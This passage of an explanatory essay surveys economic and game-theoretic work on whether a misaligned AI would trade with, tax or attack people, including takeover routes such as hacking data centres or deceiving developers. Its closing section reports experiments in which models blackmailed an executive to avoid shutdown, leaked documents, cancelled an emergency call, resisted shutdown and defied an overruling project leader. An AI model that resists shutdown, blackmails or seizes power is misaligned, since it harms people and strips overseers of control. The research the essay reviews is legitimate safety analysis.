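AGI would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. Suppose the exponents in a Cobb-Douglas production function are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. A thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut wages to about 6 per cent of their previous level. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would only halve, because land would be the only input that hadn't grown. Technology would then have to double productivity to restore wages to their previous level.

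Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, scarce land and energy would push wages down again. In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, the number of workers shrank until pay recovered. AGI would remove that floor, because the lowest possible wage would depend on the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

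### The case for trade and law

Although Barnett expects human wages to collapse eventually, he doubts that AIs would attack people. In online discussions, he has argued that writers on instrumental convergence overlook lawful ways to get what one wants. Most people want food, houses and money, but few become burglars, because working and buying are usually easier and safer. If the law let it own property, an AI that wanted paperclips could likewise sell its services and buy them with the income. A more skilled AI could earn more this way.

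Barnett sees the legal system as a compromise that lets people with different goals pursue them without hurting each other. He thinks people's concern for one another doesn't explain well why they obey the law, because if they shared all their goals, they would hardly need criminal law.

Taking power by force takes a lot of resources and may fail. Everyone whose goals it threatened, including other AIs, would have a reason to resist. Someone might discover the plan early, especially if the AI needed many allies. Barnett also expects alliances to include both AIs and people, so a future war might not be between humans and machines.

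He suggests that people could live on income from property and welfare payments rather than wages. They would start with a lot of wealth, and he compares them to retired people, whom others generally don't rob even though many couldn't defend themselves. AIs would have a further reason to respect people's property. Each AI will become obsolete as newer ones appear, so an AI that helped rob the weak would set a precedent for stronger AIs to rob it later.

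This is a good reason not to assume that an AI with strange goals would turn to crime. But the comparison with people works best while AIs are roughly as strong as those around them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who could turn on him. An AI that could run and defend its own factories wouldn't need such support. The comparison with retirement is also imperfect, because pensioners can vote and most younger people expect to grow old. Since AIs will become obsolete but never human, they could agree to protect obsolete AIs and still take from humans.

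A much stronger group can trade with a weaker one and steal from it at the same time. European colonists traded with Native Americans for furs and deerskins on a large scale, and Native American shell beads were for a time legal currency in Massachusetts. The colonists relied on Native American hunters for much of the fur, but they also took a great deal of land, which they could farm without the people who had lived there.

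### Trading with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this isn't because ants are weak or have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or look for leaks inside walls. We can't get most of this work by force, because we can only take their dirt and a few crumbs.

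She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and that $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. For that $5, they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would cost about $35 an hour, and cleaning floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over us.

Grace thinks the real obstacle is communication. People have no way to explain a job to ants or to show them that payment would follow, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI, however, could talk to us. She doubts that we would need to understand its most advanced ideas, since even an offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" could help both sides.

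This convincingly explains why we don't trade with ants, but it removes only one obstacle to trade with AI. Ants can do things our machines can't yet do, whereas Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She replies that this may not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people could keep some niche uses for a while. They could also offer to move out of the way, but an AI would pay no more for that than it would cost to remove them by force, and the offer doesn't help people who have nowhere else to go.

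### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when a superintelligence would hold back even if it gave no weight to human welfare. In his scenario, its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson then removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time.

At first, people can punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it would rather buy zinc than be punished for stealing it. If a theft costs people 10 and punishing it costs them 6, they will punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If punishing the theft would cost them 15, they will let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AI, as societies tolerate some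 crime. An AI could exploit this by keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing, unless people committed to punishing every theft.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas and people can move some of their production there. Say the AI can take 100 units of zinc this year by seizing everything, after which people leave and it gets only 20 a year. If it takes just 50, they stay and it gets 50 every year. Seizing everything therefore gains it 50 units now and loses it 30 in each later year. In general, it does better by holding back when

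δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets at once by seizing everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, and *T* is what it gets every year by holding back. The number δ is what a unit next year is worth to it compared with a unit now. With these figures, it holds back if δ is at least 0.625. This protection also depends on some rival treating people better. If all the AIs took equally much, or agreed not to compete, people would gain nothing by moving.

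In the third case people can't leave, because a single AI controls everything. The same formula applies, but output now falls because people who have lost everything have no reason to produce more than they need. A patient AI would therefore tax people rather than take everything, leaving them enough to make further work worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a secure autocrat would do the same. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan.

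In the second and third cases, the AI takes part of what people make and gives them nothing in return. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, and suggests that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if doing so raised their output enough. People might survive under such an AI, but they would still be disempowered.

Finally, Thompson considers an AI with only one chance to deal with people, so it has no interest in what they produce later. The AI will take any large stock of zinc they have. People therefore produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves no stock to steal, and the AI can get more zinc only by paying in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people to do something else is worth 7. The AI will pay in advance if waiting for the zinc reduces the value of the purchase by no more than 30 per cent. Otherwise it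 leaves people alone, at subsistence level. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

The AI in this last case can trade, steal or leave, but it can't threaten to kill people unless they work. If it could, it might get the zinc without paying. The model also ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take back what it paid. That assumption is reasonable if it paid in food that people have already eaten, but less so if it paid in gold.

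Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that people can neither punish nor escape. He is right that robbing people isn't necessarily the best policy for an AI that is very strong and indifferent to them. But he counts patience as a protection because he assumes the AI will keep wanting what people make.

### Would human work stay worth having?

Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but it would leave the zinc to them because its time would be worth more on something like interstellar engineering. As with the chips and meals, the argument leaves out what else the AI could do with the land and energy that people use.

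Suppose the AI in the third case can also clear people away and build its own automated mine. It gets no zinc in the first year, while it builds the mine, and 60 units in every later year. The table shows the total value of each policy to AIs that differ in patience.

| Policy | Zinc in first year | Zinc in each later year | Total value if δ = 0.5 | Total value if δ = 0.7 | Total value if δ = 0.95 |
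|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize everything | 100 | 20 | 120 | 147 | 480 |
| Tax people | 50 | 50 | 100 | 167 | 1,000 |
| Replace people | 0 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 1,140 |

The least patient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and the most patient one replaces them. So patience can become a danger to people once an AI can do better without them. Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need human goods, and suggests that people could still give it something in return for limiting the harm it does. But he doesn't explain what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them and could take whatever they had.

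How long people's work would stay valuable depends partly on how much computing power it would take to replace them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power used to replace a worker isn't available for anything else. But the most that a worker can earn is

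highest wage = *A* × α

where α is the amount of computing power needed to do the worker's job and *A* is the value of what one unit of it can produce elsewhere. For example, if replacing a cook takes three units, each of which could otherwise produce $20 of output an hour, the cook can earn at most $60 an hour. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. This is more optimistic about wages than Barnett's forecast, largely because nothing in the model, such as land, stays fixed as computing power grows.

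Restrepo explains why AI would eventually do some of every essential kind of work, rather than leave some kinds entirely to people as Ricardo's example might lead us to expect. A growing economy needs more of every essential kind of work, but the number of people doesn't keep pace with the number of computers. If the AI made all the chips and people made all the meals, meals would eventually run short and the AI would start cooking too.

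The price of a meal would then settle at the AI's own cost of making one, a whole chip. The person would earn 4 chips an hour instead of 2, but the AI would no longer gain anything from the trade. It would be no worse off if the person weren't there, and better off if it had the person's land. Restrepo's model doesn't include theft, and a single AI with no rival buyers could pay less and keep some of the gain. But high wages don't show that an AI would have a reason to keep people alive.

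By Restrepo's figures, this point could still be far away. He puts the combined capacity of today's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and that of one human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>, at which point people's share would be less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup>. But an AI may need much less computing power to do someone's job than that person's brain uses, so people could lose their importance much sooner.

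In other economic models, people also work alongside more capable AI for some time. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates a market in which all fourteen human workers keep their jobs after AI firms enter, but their wages fall. People remain worth hiring as long as their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing power, and are still better than their alternatives. In another simulation, some people who coordinate others' work lose their jobs once AI gets better at coordination.

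*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep an advantage in checking AI's work and in setting its aims. But checking will require increasing expertise, so fewer people will be able to do it, and the paper calls the advantage in setting aims "strictly provisional". Both kinds of work also depend on people being in charge. A misaligned AI that had taken control wouldn't need people to set its aims, and it would need them to check its work only if they could find mistakes that it couldn't.

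### Chances, routes and the value of peace

Even an AI that would be better off without people might not attack them, because the attack could fail. In 2024 Carlsmith set out a framework for deciding when an AI would try to take over. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, care about results in the world, and look far enough ahead to benefit from a takeover. For example, an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. An AI that meets these conditions compares its best takeover plan with its best option that doesn't involve taking over.

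The comparison depends on how much the AI values control, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. In a simple version, a route to power is worth

*p*(*V* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of being in control, *c* is the AI's dislike of the steps it would have to take, and *F* is the value of failing. The AI attacks if any route is worth more to it than peace.

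Suppose control is worth 100 to an AI, failure is worth 0 and peace is worth 60. Training has given it a strong dislike of killing and lying, but only a weak dislike of hacking.

| Route | Chance of success | Dislike of the steps | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an engineered virus | 95% | 60 | 38 |
| Deceiving its developers for years | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Hacking into data centres | 80% | 10 | 72 |

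If the AI had only the first two routes, it would keep the peace, even though it would be almost sure to win. With the third route available, it would seize power instead. An AI with more routes is more likely to have one that avoids everything it dislikes, so a few strong aversions protect people best when there are only a few ways to seize power.

People could make the AI prefer peace again in several ways. Better security at the data centres could cut the hacking route's chance of success to 60 per cent and its value to 54. Raising the value of the peaceful option from 60 to 75 would also be enough. If the AI valued failure at −100 instead of 0, the hacking route would be worth only 52. And if the AI needed three allies with different goals and had to share control equally with them, control might be worth only 25 to it, and none of the routes would be worth taking.

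Trade with people makes peace more valuable to the AI. It can also make control less valuable if the fighting would destroy what people produce. Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift might not want it if they had to bomb it to rubble first.

He thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the AI being so powerful that it could easily take over in many different ways. Its aversions would rule out few of those ways, and it would have little reason to fear failure. Barnett's case for trade is persuasive for AIs that face a serious risk of losing and can get much of what they want peacefully. But an AI with a 99 per cent chance of success, by a route it didn't mind taking, would choose peace only if that gave it at least 99 per cent of what it could get by taking control.

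## Why might people and AI fight when a deal would serve both better?

An AI that expected to win a fight might still prefer a deal, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. States are in the same position, yet they sometimes go to war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that rational states would both prefer to fighting. So opposed interests alone can't explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from finding the settlement or keeping to it.

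### The range of possible deals

Suppose people and an AI disagree about how to divide the world's output, which we can count as 1. If they fight, people have a 0.7 chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 0.1 whoever wins. People can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and the AI can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any human share between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better than war for both. In general, the range of deals runs from

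*p* − *c*<sub>H</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>

where *p* is people's chance of winning, *c*<sub>H</sub> is the cost of war to people and *c*<sub>A</sub> is its cost to the AI. The more destructive the war would be, the wider the range.

The deal needn't be fair. If people's chance of winning were only 0.1, the range would run from 0 to 0.2.

In *The Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) lists four reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may have different information, be unable to trust each other's promises, or be unable to divide what they want, or peace itself may be too burdensome. Compromises are usually possible even over an off switch, which seems impossible to divide. For example, people could pause the AI and restart it later.

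In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AI. He expects poor information, shifts in power, and a lack of what he calls focal points to be unusually severe problems.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the total value at stake by fighting. If people think their chance of winning is 0.9, they won't accept a share below 0.8. If the AI thinks people's chance is only 0.5, it won't concede more than 0.6. No deal satisfies both, although at least one estimate must be wrong. The two sides can't agree whenever each is more optimistic about itself than the other side is and their estimates differ by more than 0.2, their combined loss from fighting.

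Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds in a war between people and AI would be hard to judge. Nobody has fought such a war before, and many weapons that work on people would do nothing to software. There is no obvious way to convert an AI system's test scores into its chance of winning a war. Even the people who train an AI have little insight into how it will pursue a goal, and its behaviour in a new setting may surprise them.

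Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't cause disagreement, since both sides could be unsure in the same way. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and many people to assume that an AI could only ever be a docile tool. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and these bluffs are harder to detect when nobody knows much about AI capabilities.

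An AI couldn't always settle people's doubts about its strength by demonstrating it, because the demonstration might make it weaker. If it could shut down a country's power grid through an unknown flaw in the software, for example, doing so would let engineers find and repair the flaw.

### Promises the AI would later break

Better information can't solve the problem of shifting power. Suppose the AI is improving, and people's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 to 0.1 in a few years. The AI could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.2.

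If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 both now and later, because whoever wins stays in control. If they wait, the most the AI can offer is the whole of today's output and 0.2 of later output. Let *w* be the weight that people give to the later period when they average over time. Waiting is then worth at most

(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*w*

which is less than 0.6 once *w* is above one half.

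| Weight of the later period | Fighting now | Waiting, on the best terms the AI would keep to | A promise of 0.7 throughout, if the AI kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The last column shows why the war is wasteful. If people received 0.7 throughout, they would do better than by fighting, and the AI would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 0.8 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 0.3. People can foresee this, and may attack an AI that has done them no harm. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later.

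Only a large shift in power would cause this. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the AI would later concede up to 0.6, and people could do at least as well by waiting as by fighting now. Goldstein cites other work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to keep the peace by bargaining if power shifts gradually. But a series of small concessions, each better for people than war at the time, could still reduce their share from 0.7 to 0.2.

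Goldstein expects AI to improve in ways that would make the problem worse. Developers keep spending more on data and computing, which has improved AI systems fairly predictably. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AI systems that help build better ones could speed up progress. He compares this with cases in which one state attacked another to stop it from growing stronger, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

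Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism can make both sides rush to strike first. Suppose people's chance of winning is 0.7 if they strike first but 0.6 if the AI does. After subtracting the 0.1 that each side loses by fighting, people can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from striking first, and the AI can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The range of deals therefore shrinks to those that give people between 0.6 and 0.7. If people's chance fell below 0.5 when the AI struck first, no deal would be acceptable to both sides.

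It also affects bargains over things that would change who is stronger. Goldstein's examples are an AI's freedom to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off. An AI that gave people a reliable off switch could do little to resist their next demand. If people allowed the AI some self-improvement, it would be in a better position to demand more.

### An AI that expects to be replaced

AI systems as a group may be gaining power while any particular AI is about to lose it. If an AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and the owner could replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, the owner has a strong reason to do so, and the existing AI would then be the side whose power is declining.

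Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a fight now and none after people retrain it, and that fighting now is worth 0.2 to it. If people let it use 0.3 of the world's output for its own goals until it is retrained, and nothing afterwards, it does better to fight when the period after retraining has more than a third of the total weight for the AI. If that period has more than four fifths of the weight, the AI does better to fight even if people offer it all of the world's output until then.

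An AI that can achieve its goal before the retraining loses nothing from it. But an AI whose goal lies decades ahead cares almost entirely about what happens after the retraining, so it might act now even if its chance of success is small.

People have a weaker reason to start a war early in this case. Defeating today's AI would do little to protect them from a stronger one next year if companies went on to build it. A preventive war makes sense for people only if winning would let them stop or control the development of stronger AIs.

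### Wars without limits

States often limit their wars without a formal agreement. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States avoided attacking each other's territory. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that such restraint depends on focal points, meaning solutions that each side expects the other to find obvious. If several people try to write down the same positive number without talking, most choose 1. In a war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

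Goldstein gives this example of the choice between total and limited war. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People fight a total war | People fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that expects the other to wage total war does better by waging it too. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to show it too.

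Goldstein thinks people and AI would lack the similarities that make it easy to agree on restraint. An AI may have no civilians, so people couldn't offer to spare them in return for the safety of human civilians. It may also have no cities of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human ones, so people couldn't agree to bomb only the enemy's territory. Chemical and biological weapons might threaten only people.

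This better explains how a war might escalate than how one might start. The prospect of total war could even make a deal easier, because both sides would lose more by fighting. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting instead of 0.1, the range of deals in the original example would run from 0.4 to 1.

Goldstein suggests remedies for each cause. Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems work would help both sides judge their odds in a conflict. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, especially on AI systems improving one another, would make shifts in power smaller. To create focal points, people could separate civilian AIs from military ones, publish a list matching each human city to a data centre, or even give AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests more trade, as well as democratic institutions that include AIs, since democracies have rarely fought each other.

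Some of these proposals work against others. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together, but then no AI could promise anything on behalf of the rest. Giving AIs a territory would create a clear border, but it would also make the AIs harder to defeat.

His analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks the model isn't useful for understanding conflict with a much stronger AI, just as it isn't useful for understanding people stepping on anthills. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with almost nothing.

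Even if AIs were only as powerful as humans, no one could predict a war from these causes. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, Virginia Law Review) argues that present law makes such a war likely. An AI is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain it at will, and the state would help the company if the AI resisted. The article gives this table for a capable, misaligned AI, with the AI's payoff first.

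| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" covers anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by people.

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

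Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter, only their order. But the order depends on a lone attack being very profitable. If it were worth only 2,500, because the attacker would struggle to run what it had seized, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and both could keep the peace if each expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

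They also limit the argument to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a war. People can switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one has little to fear from them.

### Why a right to exist may not be enough

People might be able to make peace by giving the AI a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people would still make the AI work mostly for them, but if it obeyed, it would get a payoff of 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring it only 1,000.

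This result is fragile. Suppose a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so that people also had only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. People would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting, leaving themselves at most 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, but then the AI would attack them, so no transfer can keep the peace.

The AI also has reason to doubt that the right would last. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. If the AI expects this, it faces the original dilemma again.

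### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. Their aim is to protect people, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own goal. Without a contract, whichever side went second could take the benefit and give nothing in return. A contract would let the other side sue. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue over harm would stop people from threatening to destroy it to get better terms.

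In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so 1,667 trades bring it slightly more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides gain more from a long series of trades than from war.

The calculation leaves out three important things. One is impatience. According to a footnote, if later gains counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more trades. But if each trade was worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be better however long they traded. More frequent trade could solve this. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would value an endless series of 84 trades a year at slightly more than 5,000.

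The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned. A real AI might keep its earlier profits, so only future trades would give it a reason for peace. An AI that had completed 10,000 trades and expected no more would have no profits to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires having no fixed last trade.

The third omission is more serious. In the model, the attacker's payoff is fixed while the gains from trade keep growing, but an AI that won a war could go on producing with everything it had seized. If it could earn 3 a round by itself, it would lose nothing by ending trade and would gain 5,000 at once. Peace therefore depends on how much more the AI can earn with people than without them.

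There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people who continued to need one another.

### When trade loses its value

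Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. The two sides could exchange resources for a while, but once each held what it valued most, only human work would give the AI a reason to keep trading. Their proposal relies on comparative advantage to keep that work valuable, which they say requires the AI to be short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it were short of energy, it would do better to take people's supply and let them starve.

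They suggest that AI could help end an energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. But people also use land, which raises the same problem.

Trade can also ease the problem of shifting power while AIs still need people. In the earlier example, people feared a future in which the AI would concede at most 0.2. Suppose trade raises total output from 1 to 1.5, and war would reduce it to 1 again. The AI could still expect only 0.8 from fighting, so it would now concede up to 0.7. People would have less reason to attack early, although the AI might offer them much less than 0.7, because by then people could expect nothing from a war. If the AI stopped needing people, it would again concede at most 0.2. People who expected that to happen suddenly would have the same reason to fight now as in the earlier example.

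### If AIs come to own most things

An AI with property rights could become very powerful without breaking any law. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while people's grows by 2 per cent. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 61 years. They could spend some of it on weapons, political influence or better AI, and then attack when people no longer had a chance of winning.

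Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so in most cases giving it rights would at worst delay the war. They accept that a delayed war could be worse, because people might have won the earlier one. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without supervision and from buying weapons or political influence. Punishment would also become more effective if AIs owned property, because they could be fined.

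Their reply depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. If people could have kept the AI under control without giving it rights, granting them creates a new danger. Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late. They argue that early rights would show AIs that people meant to cooperate, and that people could override those rights if AIs became dangerous. The second argument weakens the first, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw.

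Guive Assadi has also argued for AI property rights. Barnett's point about precedent supports them too, since an AI that owns property has more to lose if robbing people makes everyone's property less secure.

But AIs might still make an exception for people, and a historical example from Salib and Goldstein suggests that such exceptions can last. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of the people it convicted, including many merchants of Jewish descent. Other merchants then became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, partly because they couldn't recover loans from someone in prison, but the selective robbery continued anyway.

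### Can either side trust the law?

Salib and Goldstein argue that law shapes what judges, police and companies do by default, and that it can show each side what the other intends. They don't claim that it can overcome every difference in power. A strong AI might ignore a court, and people might abolish the AI's rights.

The proposal doesn't rule out war. Even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The more each side gains from trade, the less it needs to trust the other before choosing peace.

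| Value of lasting trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | At least 91% |
| 6,000 | At least 50% |
| 10,000 | At least 17% |

If trade is only slightly better than a successful attack, even slight suspicion between the two sides can start a war. A law that both expect to last could prevent that, but it would do little to protect people once the AI could safely ignore it.

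### Deals with an AI that is about to lose its power

Lukas Finnveden has worked on deals with misaligned AIs, in which people offer an AI something it wants in return for its cooperation. People could make such a deal with a single AI, without waiting for the law to change. For example, an AI that expects its developer to retrain it might agree to reveal its real goals and not resist, in exchange for resources to be spent on those goals later.

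Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance of seizing control, and failure would be worth nothing to it. If the developer offers something the AI values a tenth as much as control, the AI should accept only if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to keep its promise. If the AI valued the offer twice as much, any probability above 25 per cent would be enough.

An AI that reveals its goals in exchange for payment has to trust the developer, because it gives up its chance of escape immediately and gets paid later, when it can no longer do anything about a broken promise. The developer could make payment more likely by giving the money to an independent trustee in advance, or by signing a contract that someone else could enforce on the AI's behalf. The developer could also build a record of keeping promises to weaker AIs.

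The AI would still have to decide whether the offer was real. Developers test AI systems in invented situations, so an AI has reason to suspect that an offer of payment for a confession is another test. To make its offers believable, a developer would need some way to mark them as real, and could never use that mark in a test.

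## What do present AI systems do when a goal conflicts with people's interests?

An AI that suspects every offer is a test is hard to bargain with, and the same suspicion makes it hard to experiment on. Still, experiments and a few real incidents are the only direct evidence of how AI systems treat people whose interests conflict with their goals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Companies now run many of these models as agents, which can send email, edit files or use other programs to carry out a task.

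### Threats of replacement and conflicts of goals

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on models from across the industry. In the best-known scenario, an agent at a fictional company learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the agent down. In a second, the agent can leak confidential documents. In a third, the executive is trapped in an overheating server room with too little oxygen, and the agent can cancel the call to emergency services.

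The scenarios can pressure an agent in two ways, by threatening to replace it and by creating a conflict between the goal in its instructions and what the company now wants. It matters which pressure leads to harm, because on Bostrom's account an AI has reason to resist replacement only if being replaced would make its goal less likely to be achieved.

*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent repeat from 2026, separated the effect of a threat from that of a goal conflict in DeepSeek Chat. The model blackmailed the executive in 72 per cent of runs under the standard conditions, but in only 24 per cent when it faced a threat without a goal conflict. Smaller models almost never resorted to blackmail because of a threat alone. So most of DeepSeek Chat's blackmail depended on having a goal to protect, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Its blackmail in response to a threat alone fits the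 theory less well. The model may have treated survival as valuable in itself, or it may have imitated the many human stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

The repeat covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs in each condition. The table shows how often selected models did harm under the standard instructions, as a percentage of runs.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Cancelling the emergency call |
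|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 54 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 97 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28 | 78 | 85 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 | 98 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 49 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Anthropic had reported a blackmail rate of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. In the repeat, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never blackmailed anyone. The rate for OpenAI's models fell almost as much, from 91 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1 per cent for GPT-5.4. But good behaviour in one scenario did not reliably predict good behaviour in the others. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, apparently because it couldn't plan blackmail coherently, but it leaked documents about half the time.

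Instructions made a large difference to some models. Telling GPT-4.1 not to jeopardise human safety cut its blackmail rate from 91 to 9 per cent, but the same instruction cut DeepSeek V3.2's rate only from 94 to 73 per cent. GPT-4.1 also blackmailed less when told that a compliance team would review its actions (71 per cent) than when told that nobody would see them (95 per cent). It may have been responding to the risk of getting caught, or it may have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave well.

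The agents had peaceful options, and some used them. In 67 per cent of its responses, Gemma 3 12B noticed it could blackmail the executive but instead tried to change the executive's mind with ordinary professional emails. GPT-5.5 considered exploiting the emergency in 68 per cent of runs but never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent urgent messages telling people where the executive was. It also wrote that the situation was a test, so its perfect record may partly reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

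*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes other experiments in which models working on maths problems sometimes prevented their own shutdown, even when explicitly told not to.

### Sabotage and obedience

A model can also put its own judgement ahead of the wishes of the people it works for even when nothing threatens it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put an agent on a fictional research team that was about to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent had objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, but the project leader had overruled the agent and restricted where it could post.

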